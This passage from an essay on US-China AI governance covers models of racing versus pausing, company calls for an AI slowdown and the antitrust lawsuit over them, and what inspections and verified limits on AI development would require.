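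Restraint becomes easier when losing is less painful, which supports promising to share the benefits of AI. It also becomes easier when extra speed is less likely to decide the winner. The last row is harder to interpret because, in the model, the speed a country gains by racing is tied to the risk it takes. A smaller risk makes a mutual pause harder to maintain, but it also makes a racing rival less of a threat.

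A mutual pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader is then better off pausing, whatever its rival does. The country behind is better off racing, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. If the United States is ahead, a mutual pause would be in China's interest only if China feared a loss of control more than the United States does.

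Roussel and colleagues argue that such fears are growing, and cite expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. Two of these researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their evidence is stronger on public opinion than on the views of the people who would sign a treaty. In one poll they cite, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, but Trump has not taken that position.

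The paper acknowledges that its model also leaves out a good deal. Each country chooses once, knows how bad a catastrophe would be, and acts as a single decision-maker, without elections or competing companies. There is no third country and no option to slow down a little. Pausing removes all the risk, which no real precaution would do. The model omits inspectors and secret cheating, so it can show when a government would want to keep an agreement but not how often that government would catch a rival breaking it.

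*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is small, the companies race. If it is large enough, racing is no longer stable, and each company does better to slow down when the other does. At levels of danger in between, either racing or restraint can last, depending largely on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

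### Agreement among companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by September. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

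Companies that agree to slow AI development can break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together because customers then pay more or get less. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

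Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, however, and a law would bind companies that didn't want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. His proposal would also let the government block risky training and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

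Two such waits would take four to six months, about as long as the entire American lead over China by some estimates. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models, but American lawmakers would want better evidence of that before they agreed. The wait also depends on knowing when a company has started to use a model internally, and Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden models suggests that this knowledge is essential.

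David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics with the same worry. The worry is reasonable because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for evaluators and lawyers, while a new competitor may not be able to. A compulsory wait could also help keep the current leaders ahead.

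Yet the government's power to block training would affect the leading companies first, because they train the strongest models. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and choosing evaluators the companies do not pay. Amodei's company may well profit from the rules, but that is not evidence of whether they would make AI safer.

### The case against a deal

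American critics doubt that China would keep its word. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' best AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On that view, an international inspection body would be unacceptable even if China cooperated with it.

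The critics have some historical support. In 1972, the year of the missile agreements, countries also signed a convention banning biological weapons. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme for the next two decades. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring an even larger advantage. A few hidden silos would not have changed the military balance in 1972, because each side had more than a thousand launchers. But if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive lead, one hidden project could be enough to gain it. Anyone who expects such a lead should therefore want a deal more than others do, and should also demand much better verification.

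Chinese critics have their own reasons for suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its restrictions further. The chip rule that took effect during the Shenzhen summit must have confirmed their suspicions. The result, as a headline from PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) puts it, is that "they each see the other as the problem".

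A long pause would also delay medical and scientific advances, harming people who might have benefited from them. These objections are strong against a broad moratorium that nobody can check, but much weaker against the incident channel, which gives away almost nothing and would be useful even to governments that distrust each other completely.

### What each form would need

A trade settlement on AI would need terms that both sides could count, such as named chip models and monthly tonnes of rare earths. The United States would have to accept that the deal would make China stronger in AI, and China would have to give up some of its leverage over American supply chains. Both would also have to keep the terms unchanged during later disputes, which they have rarely done.

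The two countries could start by working together on things that neither would mind the other copying, such as safety tests and accident reports. A shared laboratory would be much harder. Each government would have to conclude that it could not win alone or that winning alone was too dangerous, and each would have to contribute something that the other could not take and use on its own. Both would also have to stop their companies from continuing the work separately.

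Verified limits would require both governments to fear losing control of AI enough to prefer a mutual pause, and neither has yet shown that it does. The limits would have to apply to something large enough to find, and negotiators would have to lower them regularly as training methods improved. Inspectors would need access to data centres and chip factories in both countries, and to chip factories in Taiwan. American law would have to bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as firmly as the treaty bound China, and other countries with enough chips would have to join.

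The two countries would also need a bargain that made up for their unequal computing power. China might accept a smaller share in return for guaranteed access to the benefits of the best models, or the United States might accept an equal ceiling because it feared its own companies' next models. Finally, inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a hidden project could produce a decisive lead in three months, inspections every six months would be too infrequent.
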